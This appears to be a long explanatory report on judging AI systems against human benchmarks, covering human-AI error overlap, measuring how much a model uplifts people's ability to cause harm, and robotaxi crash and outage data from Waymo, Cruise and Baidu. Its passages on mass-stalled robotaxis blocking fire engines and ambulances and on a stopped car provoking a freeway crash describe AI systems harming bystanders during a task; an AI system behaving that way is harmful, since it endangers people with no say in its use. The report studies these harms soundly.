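A researcher can even miss fewer hazards when working with a less accurate AI. If the researcher alone misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 10%, all of which the researcher also misses, together they miss 10%. With an AI that misses 30%, but whose errors are independent of the researcher's, they miss only 6%.

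Radpour expects an advisory system's errors to be largely independent of human lapses, since software doesn't get tired or stop noticing a familiar danger. Independence is plausible for lapses caused by fatigue, but less so when a hazard is hard for everyone to see or is missing from the textbooks that people and models both learn from. Radpour also acknowledges that errors coincide when people defer uncritically to the AI.

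False alarms may matter more than the paper suggests. Radpour treats them as a nuisance, much less serious than a missed hazard. But if each checker flags 10% of safe cases and their errors are independent, the pair flags 19%. People who get many useless warnings may start to ignore the useful ones, which would move the pair towards the 55 in the table. Experiments are needed to find out how people respond to AI advice.

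### How much a model adds to a person's ability to do harm

Some risks come from people who want to do harm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring "harmful capability uplift", the extra ability to cause harm that a person gets from a model beyond what ordinary tools already provide. They recommend at least three test conditions: people working alone with tools such as web search, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The main measure is a ratio:

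Uplift = performance of people with the AI ÷ performance of people without it

Suppose 4% of novices complete a task using web search, and 20% complete it when they also have the model. Testing the model alone helps explain this fivefold uplift. If the model also succeeds 20% of the time, people may simply be passing on its answers.

This proposal still uses human performance as the baseline. Researchers compare people who use the AI with similar people who don't, to measure what the AI adds.

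Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have to use safer stand-in tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking that results on a stand-in predict results on similar tasks, for example by explaining more than a quarter of the variation in new data. That threshold is fairly low, and nobody can check whether results on the safe tasks predict results on the dangerous one.

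The uplift ratio is the same whether the success rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 10% to 50%, though the second rise is far more alarming if the same number of people try. If nobody succeeds without the AI, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny, but in a small study one lucky participant could produce it. They do ask for studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold uplift, and they criticise existing studies by AI companies for small samples and missing control groups.

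Kulveit and colleagues make the broadest proposal. They object to calling a problem solved once an AI working alone beats a person working alone, and want researchers to ask how much better people do with AI. They suggest first giving software developers real problems from open-source projects under four conditions: the person alone, the AI alone, the two working together live, and the two working separately on a shared task. They would keep solo tests as a cheap first screen. Much of their case is economic, since they fear that testing whether AI can replace workers encourages companies to build AI that does. They may be right, but this reason for testing pairs is separate from the safety argument.

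### Where does the system end?

Critics can object that a mixed system has no natural boundary, so anyone who wants a particular verdict can pick a boundary that produces it. If we count only crashes, Waymo's cars did well in the blackout. If we include the remote staff, we must also count the queue, and if we include the fire service, we must count the blocked engines. If we include the electricity company, the episode begins with a fire at a substation.

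Researchers in the joint-system tradition don't worry much about where to draw the system's boundary. Baxter, in *Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2011), says that the boundary depends on the purpose of the system and the focus of the analysis, and that analysts should make it explicit. *Work with technology* describes the choice of how much to include as "entirely pragmatic". But *State of science*, a review of research on human error, makes the problem harder by describing systems that include people as "indivisible", which, taken literally, would rule out any boundary short of the whole world.

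The pragmatic answer works for a researcher with no stake in the result, but less well when a company's permit depends on the result. One remedy is to set the boundary before collecting the data, and to include everyone whose actions or safety the machine could plausibly affect. For a driverless taxi, this would include emergency services but not the electricity company, whose behaviour doesn't depend on the cars. The test should still cover power cuts.

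The human benchmark also requires someone to choose its boundaries. Waymo's comparison, for example, leaves out freeways and crashes in which nothing touches its car, for good reasons. The human benchmark's advantage is that its boundaries are narrower and easier to state.

The word "system" can also have a narrower meaning. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends testing systems as well as models, but it uses "system" to mean the application built around a model, with its filters, tools and data. Testing the application is useful because a chatbot connected to a shop's payment software can issue a wrong refund as well as describe one. However, this doesn't test a mixed system, and the institute lists equivalent human performance as one possible standard for passing.

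### Blame

Testing the whole system may seem unfair to the machine's maker. If pedestrians become careless because driverless cars always stop, and a human driver then hits one, the test counts the injury against the driverless cars. Their maker could fairly say that the pedestrian and the driver were at fault.

Leveson would reply that looking for someone to blame is a poor way to prevent the next accident. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, damaging control cables. The pilot landed safely. Investigators recommended changes to the aircraft's design, but its maker, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and looked only for a way to stop handlers forcing it shut. In March 1974 the same thing happened to a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died. The US aviation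 regulator ordered changes to every DC-10 only after this second accident.

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson argues that the choice of a "root cause" is arbitrary, because an investigator can always go one step further back. Investigators often stop at a person's mistake because it is familiar, or because the next step would embarrass somebody. A mixed-system test avoids that choice by comparing how much harm occurs with the machine and without it, whoever is at fault.

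This answers the objection about blame, but not the one about cost. If a regulator refuses a permit because pedestrians have become careless, the maker loses money even if the regulator doesn't blame it. McDonnell Douglas could redesign its door, while a car company can do much less about people who step into the road. So it seems reasonable to count all the harm when deciding whether there is a problem, and then ask who is best placed to fix it, since that will sometimes be the city and sometimes nobody.

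### Proof that takes too long

The objection with the most at stake is that requiring system-wide proof could keep a life-saving machine off the road. Waymo's share of traffic is still too small for a region's crash total to rule out a harmful spillover. A regulator who insisted on ruling it out might wait for years, and the delay could lead to the avoidable deaths that Kalra and Groves warned about.

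Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that large studies with people take months, while new AI models appear much faster. They propose using past studies to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, and then forecasting a new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run trials with people only as spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. This would be much quicker, but it relies on the sort of benchmark they criticise for missing how people use models. Forecasts based on older models are also likely to be least reliable for a model that can do something new.

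Another approach, used by system-safety engineers, is to analyse hazards before there is any harm to count. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* says that engineers usually can't predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but can prevent whole classes of accidents by studying the hazards. For driverless taxis, one hazard is that many cars block the road at once. An engineer looking for possible causes can notice that the cars wait for remote staff, and have the cars pull over if no answer comes within a minute. This would help in a blackout, a phone network failure or a staff walkout, without the engineer having to predict which.

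A regulator could also require more evidence as the fleet grows. A few dozen cars meet few other road users and can block few streets, so the regulator could admit them based on their own crash record and a hazard analysis. It could ask for evidence about the rest of the traffic before allowing thousands.

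## Crashes between driverless cars and human drivers

A common complaint about driverless cars is that they drive carefully but cause people to crash into them. A car that brakes for no visible reason, or waits at a junction when a person would go, may surprise the driver behind. The cars' crash record includes these crashes, so comparing it with that of human drivers can test the complaint.

### The early California reports

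Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report crashes even when the damage is slight. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, looked at the first twelve reports and found the self-driving car at fault in only one. They thought that in most of the remaining crashes, the other driver had expected the self-driving car to behave differently.

Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, studied 26 reports, 22 of them from Google. In 62% of the crashes another vehicle hit the test car from behind, usually when it was stopped or barely moving. Only about 30% of crashes between ordinary cars are rear-end collisions. It is tempting to conclude that people hit self-driving cars twice as often, but Favarò and colleagues advised against this. They thought the technology was preventing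 other kinds of crash, so that mainly this kind remained. (Their own conclusion then muddles the point by describing the difference as one of frequency.)

In *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, Goodall (2021) compared how often other drivers hit California's automated test cars and human-driven cars from behind. Up to March 2020, the test cars were hit 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for the human-driven cars. The human figure came from a study that had put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers, so it included small bumps that nobody would report.

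That seems to support the complaint, but much of the gap may come from where the cars drove. In business and industrial areas, the volunteers' rate was 7.6 (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 9.4). Waymo's rate, mostly from suburban Mountain View, was 10.4 (7.5 to 14.0), so the two could be the same. Cruise, which tested in downtown San Francisco, had a rate of 43.6. Goodall also found that drivers hit stopped test cars more often than moving ones, and suspected that this had more to do with where and when the cars stopped than with sudden braking.

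Many of the crashes look ordinary when described one by one. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists 16 rear-end collisions, 14 real and two simulated, and in all but one, another vehicle hit the Waymo. In eight of the real collisions, the Waymo had stopped for a traffic light or sign, or was slowing gradually for one or for traffic ahead, as a human driver would have done.

### The IIHS study

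The California test cars had people behind the wheel, and their software is now old. The IIHS study of July 2026 gives newer evidence from cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 crash reports that companies filed with the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates, such as when General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise each reported the same crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents.

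The researchers then dropped 239 incidents that were off public roads, took place under manual driving or weren't really crashes, like running over small debris. They dropped two more that had no usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they disregarded the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side, and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the cases where no two did. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and counted both as police-reportable. They judged the other 577 too minor to report.

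Of the 159 police-reportable crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars in driverless operation. The researchers compared these with crashes that police recorded in the same urban areas and years. They left out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles, and people drove about 222 billion.

| | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
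|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Austin's result rests on two crashes, too few to show much. San Francisco's is more informative, though chance alone could put the true difference anywhere from about 4% to 56% below human drivers. The comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage there, because its cars drove mostly in the city itself, while the human figure also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas. In Waymo's own adjusted benchmark, the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco is more than five times the IIHS figure.

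The overall result is more robust. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles lowers the human average only slightly, from 4.06 to 3.84 crashes per million miles, because Waymo did a larger share of its driving in San Francisco, where the human rate is low. Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the researchers would have had to misjudge many crashes to erase Waymo's advantage. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 police-reportable crashes, over three times as many as the researchers counted.

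### Who hits whom

Teoh and colleagues also separated two-vehicle rear-end crashes by which vehicle was in front. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, or 0.04 times per million miles, compared with 0.43 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.37, so even at the top of that range Waymo's cars would hit the vehicle ahead little more than a third as often as human drivers do.

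Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 13 times, or 0.26 times per million miles. The human rate is again 0.43, because every rear-end crash involves one striking car and one struck car. The ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate is 0.60, with an interval of 0.35 to 1.03.

The study describes this as a rate 40% lower than that of human drivers. That is the best estimate, but the 95% interval narrowly includes a ratio of 1, so it doesn't rule out that people hit Waymo's cars as often as they hit each other's. If they did, 50 million miles would produce about 22 of these crashes on average, and chance would produce 13 or fewer about 3% of the time. The interval would exclude equal rates only if that chance were below 2.5%.

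The complaint would be right only if the ratio were above 1, which the interval makes very unlikely. But this result is more fragile than the overall one. If the researchers had judged nine more hits from behind to be police-reportable, the difference from human drivers would have disappeared. Across all companies, they set aside 209 front-to-rear crashes as too minor.

This may also explain why Goodall found such a different result. That study counted every bump, while the IIHS study counted only crashes serious enough to report. Driverless cars could get many light taps at traffic lights without being in serious crashes more often. Waymo says that in 43% of its reported crashes, not counting those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mile per hour. It also says there is no reliable human figure to compare this with, so nobody knows whether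 today's driverless cars get more light taps than human drivers do.

### Share and rate

The early California figure of 62% was a share of crashes. A share can rise while the number of crashes per mile falls, as happened in the IIHS data.

| | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 64 | 900,509 |
| Hit from behind, two vehicles | 13 | 96,452 |
| Share of crashes | 20% | 11% |
| Hits from behind per million miles | 0.26 | 0.43 |

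Hits from behind make up nearly twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes, yet they happen 40% less often per mile. The two comparisons are linked by a simple formula:

Ratio of shares = ratio of rates for one type of crash ÷ ratio of rates for all crashes

For Waymo this is 0.60 ÷ 0.32, or about 1.9. If a car never caused a crash, a very high share of its crashes would be hits from behind, because all of them would come from other people's mistakes. The share would look the same if the car drove badly enough to provoke those hits, so it can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

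The same caution applies to a newer set of crashes. For *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, a journalist read Waymo's reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, or 62%, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In half of these, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In 13 it was moving, in six it was giving way to someone, and in four it had stopped for a passenger. In the remaining crash, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped cars. One of the 48 was fatal. A motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, fell into the path of another car and died.

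This share doesn't show whether people hit Waymo's cars more or less often per mile than they hit each other's. In the IIHS data, they hit Waymo's less often. Understanding AI estimates that Waymo drove at least 100 million miles in the period, so the rate is at most 0.48 crashes per million miles, but there is no figure for human drivers that covers exactly this set of crashes.

The individual reports are more useful for spotting where a Waymo may have provoked a crash. One Waymo stopped because it detected a possible emergency vehicle nearby, though there may not have been one. Another started to move, then stopped and turned on its hazard lights, and Waymo didn't explain why. In a Phoenix crash that the article lists separately from the 48, a driver hit a Waymo that had braked for a dog. At least one car was standing in a no-stopping zone. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, suggested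 judging such cases by whether the stop was lawful or by whether a taxi would have stopped there. So the complaint is sometimes right, but most of the 48 hits look like ordinary inattention by the driver behind.

### Waymo's own results by crash type

Waymo has more miles to analyse than IIHS did. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study from the company, covered 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% below the human benchmark, with an interval of 87% to 99%. Crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent. The study found no crash type in which Waymo was significantly worse than people, but its summary doesn't list front-to-rear crashes among the significant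 improvements.

By December 2025 the total had reached 170.7 million miles, and Waymo could report a significant fall in front-to-rear crashes too. It was still much smaller than the others:

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 262 | 10 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 102 | 57 | −44% |
| With a pedestrian | 66 | 5 | −92% |
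| Single vehicle | 46 | 2 | −96% |
| With a cyclist | 46 | 7 | −85% |
| With a motorcyclist | 31 | 6 | −81% |

The front-to-rear row combines crashes in which the Waymo ran into someone with crashes in which someone ran into the Waymo. For human drivers the two types are about equally common, so roughly 51 of the 102 expected crashes would be hits from behind. Waymo doesn't break down its 57 crashes this way, but if the proportion matches the IIHS data, where 13 of 15 were hits from behind, about 49 of the 57 were too.

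By this rough estimate, people injure someone by rear-ending a Waymo about as often per mile as by rear-ending each other's cars, though chance could move the ratio by about a quarter in either direction. Nearly all of the 44% reduction would then come from Waymo's cars hardly ever running into anyone. The airbag figures give a similar result. Waymo's cars were in 21 front-to-rear crashes that set off an airbag, compared with an expected 35 for human drivers. By the same method, about 18 of the crashes in each group were hits from behind.

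This result is less favorable to Waymo than the 40% reduction in the IIHS study, though it is within that study's interval. It still gives the complaint little support. If people run into the back of a Waymo about as often as they run into any other car, they are probably making mistakes they would have made anyway. Neither set of figures fits the doubling that the early shares seemed to suggest.

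Airbag figures also suggest that other drivers usually hit the Waymo, rather than the reverse. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were 83% below the human benchmark, while crashes that set one off in the Waymo were 96% below. In a rear-end crash, the front airbags of the car behind are the most likely to fire.

In Waymo's latest totals, through June 2026, injury crashes were 82% below the benchmark, the same as six months earlier. The company counts 841 injury crashes avoided, assuming its trips added no traffic.

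### Insurance claims

Insurance claims are a second source that doesn't depend on police reports. Swiss Re's study with Waymo covered 25 million miles. Besides fewer bodily injury claims, it found 88% fewer property damage claims than for drivers in general and 86% fewer than for people driving recent models. An earlier study of 3.8 million miles found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers and no bodily injury claims.

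These are liability claims, which people make against whoever they hold responsible for their losses. When someone drives into the back of a stopped Waymo, the claim usually goes to that driver's insurer. The studies are therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars are seldom legally responsible for harm. But like any count of at-fault crashes, they can miss crashes that the cars' driving style provokes.

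### A comparison without miles

Jang's comparison of crash types doesn't require mileage data and covers Waymo and other companies. Jang used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort crashes, based on the companies' descriptions, into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. This gave 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, the years both sources cover. Jang used two tests of whether a crash was serious enough to compare. One was whether it involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, and the other, also used by IIHS, was whether a reasonable person would report it. Jang counted a difference as a finding only if it held under both tests.

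The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also much smaller. Both results are consistent with the large per-mile reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes that Waymo reports.

For rear-end crashes, Jang used quasi-induced exposure, which estimates how much a fleet drives from the number of times it is hit from behind, instead of from miles. The reasoning is that a driver who runs into the car ahead hits whoever happens to be there, so the cars in front are a rough sample of the traffic. A fleet that drives twice as many miles should be hit twice as often. Dividing the number of times a fleet hits the car ahead by the number of times it is hit from behind then shows how often it runs into others for the amount it drives.

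Driverless cars ran into someone about 12 times for every 100 times someone ran into them, a ratio of 0.121, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23. For human drivers as a whole, the ratio is 1. Without the dominant company, the driverless ratio was 0.143, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.45. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars ran into someone twice and were run into 13 times, a similar ratio of 0.15.

The method fails if the way a car drives makes other drivers more likely to hit it. Suppose abrupt braking doubles the hits that a fleet receives. Only 50 of the 100 hits would then reflect how much the fleet drives, and the ratio should be 0.24 instead of 0.12. Braking would have to multiply the hits by more than eight to raise the ratio to 1, which the IIHS rates make very hard to believe. So the finding that driverless cars rarely run into others still holds. But the method can't test the complaint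 that driverless cars provoke crashes, because it relies on the assumption that they don't.

Jang partly checks for this bias by comparing how often driverless and human-driven cars were stationary at the moment of impact. In several types of crash other than rear-end ones, driverless cars were stationary far more often. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, for example, 65% of driverless cars were stationary, compared with 6% of human-driven cars. But in rear-end crashes, 52% of driverless cars were stationary, compared with 65% of human-driven cars, so Jang concludes that the data don't show the bias in those crashes.

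The check weakens Goodall's suspicion about stopping, and may rule out a habit of stopping in odd places, since most human-driven cars hit from behind are stationary too. But it is weak evidence about braking. A driver surprised by sudden braking may well hit the car before it has stopped, so crashes provoked this way would lower the share of rear-ended cars that were stationary.

### Empty cars and missing miles

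In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside. Of those 31 crashes, 25 damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes involving occupied cars. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that cause an injury.

Rear-end crashes are especially prone to this problem, because whiplash is a common injury for people in the car in front. A hit that would have injured a human driver's neck may injure nobody in an empty Waymo, and an IIHS researcher may then judge it too minor to report. The low injury count is a benefit, but it can hide how often people hit the cars. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer for crashes in general, and it makes the rough estimate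 from the airbag figures, which came out at parity, more trustworthy than the one from injuries.

Nearly all the per-mile evidence is about Waymo. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS data, and only 17% of them were front-to-rear, compared with 30% for Waymo. Because the data don't include Cruise's mileage, the lower share could mean that people ran into its cars less often or that its cars had more crashes of other kinds. In Goodall's data, which include mileage, drivers hit Cruise's test cars from behind about four times as often as Waymo's. The companies drove on different streets, but a gap that large is a reason not to assume that Waymo's results apply to the rest of the industry.

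A company with a poor record also has less reason to publish its mileage. Companies even have some control over what the crash reports show. Tesla withholds its descriptions of what happened, according to Understanding AI. When companies do provide descriptions, the wording can be misleading. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. Jang's AI model, which read only the companies' accounts, identified seven of them. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end ratio. The IIHS researchers relied on the written accounts to decide which car hit which, though people may interpret them more accurately than the model did.

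Teoh and colleagues want the federal government to require every company to report its miles by month and place, and whether anyone was supervising the car. They also say that people can't keep reading each crash report by hand as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

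## What driverless cars do to the traffic around them

Even a complete set of crash reports would leave out some of the harm driverless cars can do. Besides blocking roads, the cars can add traffic to a city and change how people near them drive. Researchers have measured some of these effects, but much of the evidence on the others comes from simulations.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, in central China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) put the number of cars at 100 or more. The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step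 out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes a man whose car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road and who called customer service repeatedly but got no answer.

Early the next morning, police said that nobody was hurt and that they suspected a system failure. Wang mentions online videos of cars being rear-ended, and a Chinese commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), refers to several such crashes, but nobody has published a count. China doesn't release crash data for driverless cars, and the Berkeley researcher Steven Shladover told Understanding AI that censors take down posts about their problems. The documented harm is some hours of delay and an unknown number of collisions. A truck hitting an occupied car on a fast elevated road could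 have killed people, but there are no reports that this happened.

According to the commentary, the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud computers, and each then followed its "minimal risk" strategy and stopped where it was. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communications failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software. Baidu had still not explained the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

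In April, China stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start test projects or enter new cities, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), which cites people familiar with the matter. Some cities began issuing permits again after a safety review of the industry ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in early August, but only to outer districts with simpler roads. A draft national standard completed in June would require a car to handle a lost connection without relying on remote staff.

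Human drivers fall ill or run out of fuel one at a time, so a benchmark based on records of human driving includes nothing like a hundred cars stopping within minutes from the same internal fault. A snowstorm can stop many human drivers at once, but it would probably stop driverless cars too.

The collisions would barely change a crash rate either. Apollo Go announced in February that its cars had driven over 118 million miles without a driver. If ten people ran into the stopped cars in Wuhan, that would add less than 0.1 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the four US cities IIHS studied had about 4 per million.

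A hundred cars stopped at once can do more than a hundred times the harm of one. Drivers can usually get around a single stalled car or take another road, but if the other roads are blocked too, both the drivers and the tow trucks are stuck. A regulator could set a different benchmark, such as breakdowns per million miles, but that rate wouldn't show whether the cars stopped at the same time.

### The crash near the Golden Gate Bridge

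On a rainy Saturday in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 just south of the Golden Gate Bridge, although that car was not cleared for freeways. Understanding AI describes what followed, based on Waymo's crash report. The car stopped in the right lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Over the next two minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles drove around it. Then an SUV pulled out to pass and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in it complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

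Waymo leaves the crash out of its comparison with human drivers because nothing touched its car, even though the company reported it to the government. The crash is a clear example of harm that a fleet's crash rate doesn't count, and the people hurt had no dealings with Waymo.

Of the 78 serious crashes that the journalist at Understanding AI reviewed, only two involved no contact with a Waymo. In one, a driver hit a vehicle two places behind the Waymo. Companies may never learn of some no-contact crashes, since their car can drive away before anyone collides. But to cancel their 82% advantage in injury crashes, Waymo's cars would have to cause about four and a half extra injury crashes among other vehicles for every one that involves contact with a Waymo, and nearly all of those extra crashes would have to be missing from the reports.

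Near misses are even harder to count. In March 2026 a passenger in Miami wrote that a Waymo had reached the edge of its permitted area, braked hard and stopped diagonally across a highway ramp. Several drivers swerved to avoid it during the 45 minutes it stayed there before a crew towed it.

Almost all of Waymo's apparent mistakes in the 78 crashes involved this kind of caution. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. But moving can be worse than staying put. In the 2023 crash that led Cruise to suspend its service, another vehicle threw a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. No simple rule about stopping or moving would have been right in both cases. But a company that wants a low crash rate has a reason to make its cars stop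 when the safest action is unclear, even though this causes some problems for other road users.

### Stranded cars in San Francisco

Waymo took six weeks after the December 2025 blackout to publish a count of its stalled cars. At a hearing on 9 January, its representative would not give a count, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). He acknowledged only a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed emergency vehicles.

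Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the state's robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars had spent some time in the blacked-out area between noon and 11 p.m. Those cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not continue without outside help. SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled cars must therefore be a count of stops.

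Those stops add up to at least 53 hours, and the total could be much higher because Waymo did not say how long each one lasted. In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Crews retrieved the other cars, 63 by SFCTA's count. But the 53 hours don't measure the delay to other people. Waymo says that some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals, and that its cars were sometimes stuck in the same jams as everyone else.

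A drill that simulated only the first few hours of San Francisco's power outage could well have ended with a good result. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, and Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests for remote help rose sharply. It suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* reports that nine minutes earlier, Mayor Daniel Lurie had sent a message that a Waymo was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire.

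Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a jam could mean freeing them in the right order. That is difficult for a company whose software and remote staff treat each car as independent. Smith also notes that in late 2024, a year before the blackout, a federal advisory committee had recommended emergency planning for automated vehicles.

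A fair human benchmark for that evening would be human drivers in the same blackout. They also jammed the streets, and police had to direct traffic by hand. But nobody logs how often human drivers stop for two minutes. Even for robotaxis, the CPUC did not require companies to submit details of stops without a collision until a 2024 decision, and Waymo still claims confidentiality for the figures in its quarterly reports.

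Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to tell its cars that a district has lost power. These changes address the cause of the December jam, but Waymos blocked San Francisco's streets for a different reason on 4 July 2026. Dozens stalled in the traffic after a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge, and several ran out of charge and had to be towed, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). One resident sat in traffic for two hours. Elsewhere in the city, at least two Waymos drove over lit fireworks, and one caught fire.

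The delays and the burnt car are documented, but nobody has worked out how much of the gridlock the Waymos caused, and a crowd leaving a fireworks show would have caused some without them. After the blackout, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised a larger fear, that hundreds of cars could stall during an earthquake, flood or fire. The fear is reasonable, because San Francisco has now seen driverless cars stranded in large numbers twice in seven months, but neither event was a disaster in which thousands of people had to flee.

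### Ambulances and fire engines

Harm to emergency services is better documented than harm to traffic in general. Waymos held up ambulance and fire crews in the blackout. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, reports that in February 2026 a Waymo drove past police cars at a live crime scene in Atlanta, and that in March another blocked ambulances in Austin during an active shooting.

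Emergency crews also lose time moving the cars. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, told the city's supervisors that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for robotaxis. Waymo says it knows of two cars that emergency workers moved during the blackout. At the hearing, its representatives agreed that the company relied too much on emergency crews.

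None of these accounts describes a patient who died, or a fire that spread, because a driverless car was in the way. That would be hard to establish, because investigators would need to know what would have happened if help had arrived on time. But the ambulance in San Francisco was delayed by 40 minutes, which could kill a patient in some emergencies, so it seems right to treat the obstruction itself as harm without waiting for a death.

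Texas has done roughly that. After robotaxis blocked emergency crews, the state adopted rules that require companies to hold a licence and have an emergency response plan, and that strengthen state oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A company needs the plan even if its crash rate is excellent. The rules also don't rely on a human benchmark, which would be hard to set because ordinary drivers block ambulances too, and there is no standard record of how often they do it per mile.

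### Empty miles and added traffic

Robotaxis can also cause harm just by driving more. A robotaxi has to travel empty to each passenger and wait for the next one, whereas a private car usually has at least its driver in it. California has data on this because companies must report their mileage. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* includes the miles each vehicle in its pilot programmes travels in passenger service.

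*Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic* describes an analysis by Abdelhalim, which found that the share of Waymo's miles driven with a passenger rose to about 56% and then levelled off, leaving about 44% driven empty. Distances to pick-ups have been falling as the fleet grows, probably because a car is more often nearby. The average gap between passengers has also fallen, from 28 minutes in 2023 to 18, according to Streetsblog California (2026). But ordinary ride-hailing cars also drive almost half their miles without a passenger, so Waymo has not yet gained much from controlling its whole fleet.

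Robotaxis drive some miles empty, which reduces how much human driving they replace. If every passenger would otherwise have driven, 100 robotaxi miles replace only 56 human miles. The table below converts robotaxi crashes into the number of human miles that would produce as many crashes. For 100 robotaxi miles, that is 18 human miles if the car has 82% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 65 if it has 35% fewer.

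| How passengers would otherwise have travelled | Human miles replaced by 100 robotaxi miles | Extra miles on the road | Change in crashes, if the robotaxi has 82% fewer per mile | Change in crashes, if it has 35% fewer per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a taxi that is empty just as often | 100 | 0 | −82 | −35 |
| All in their own cars | 56 | 44 | −38 | +9 |
| Half in their own cars, half by bus or on foot | 28 | 72 | −10 | +37 |
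| All by bus or on foot | 0 | 100 | +18 | +65 |

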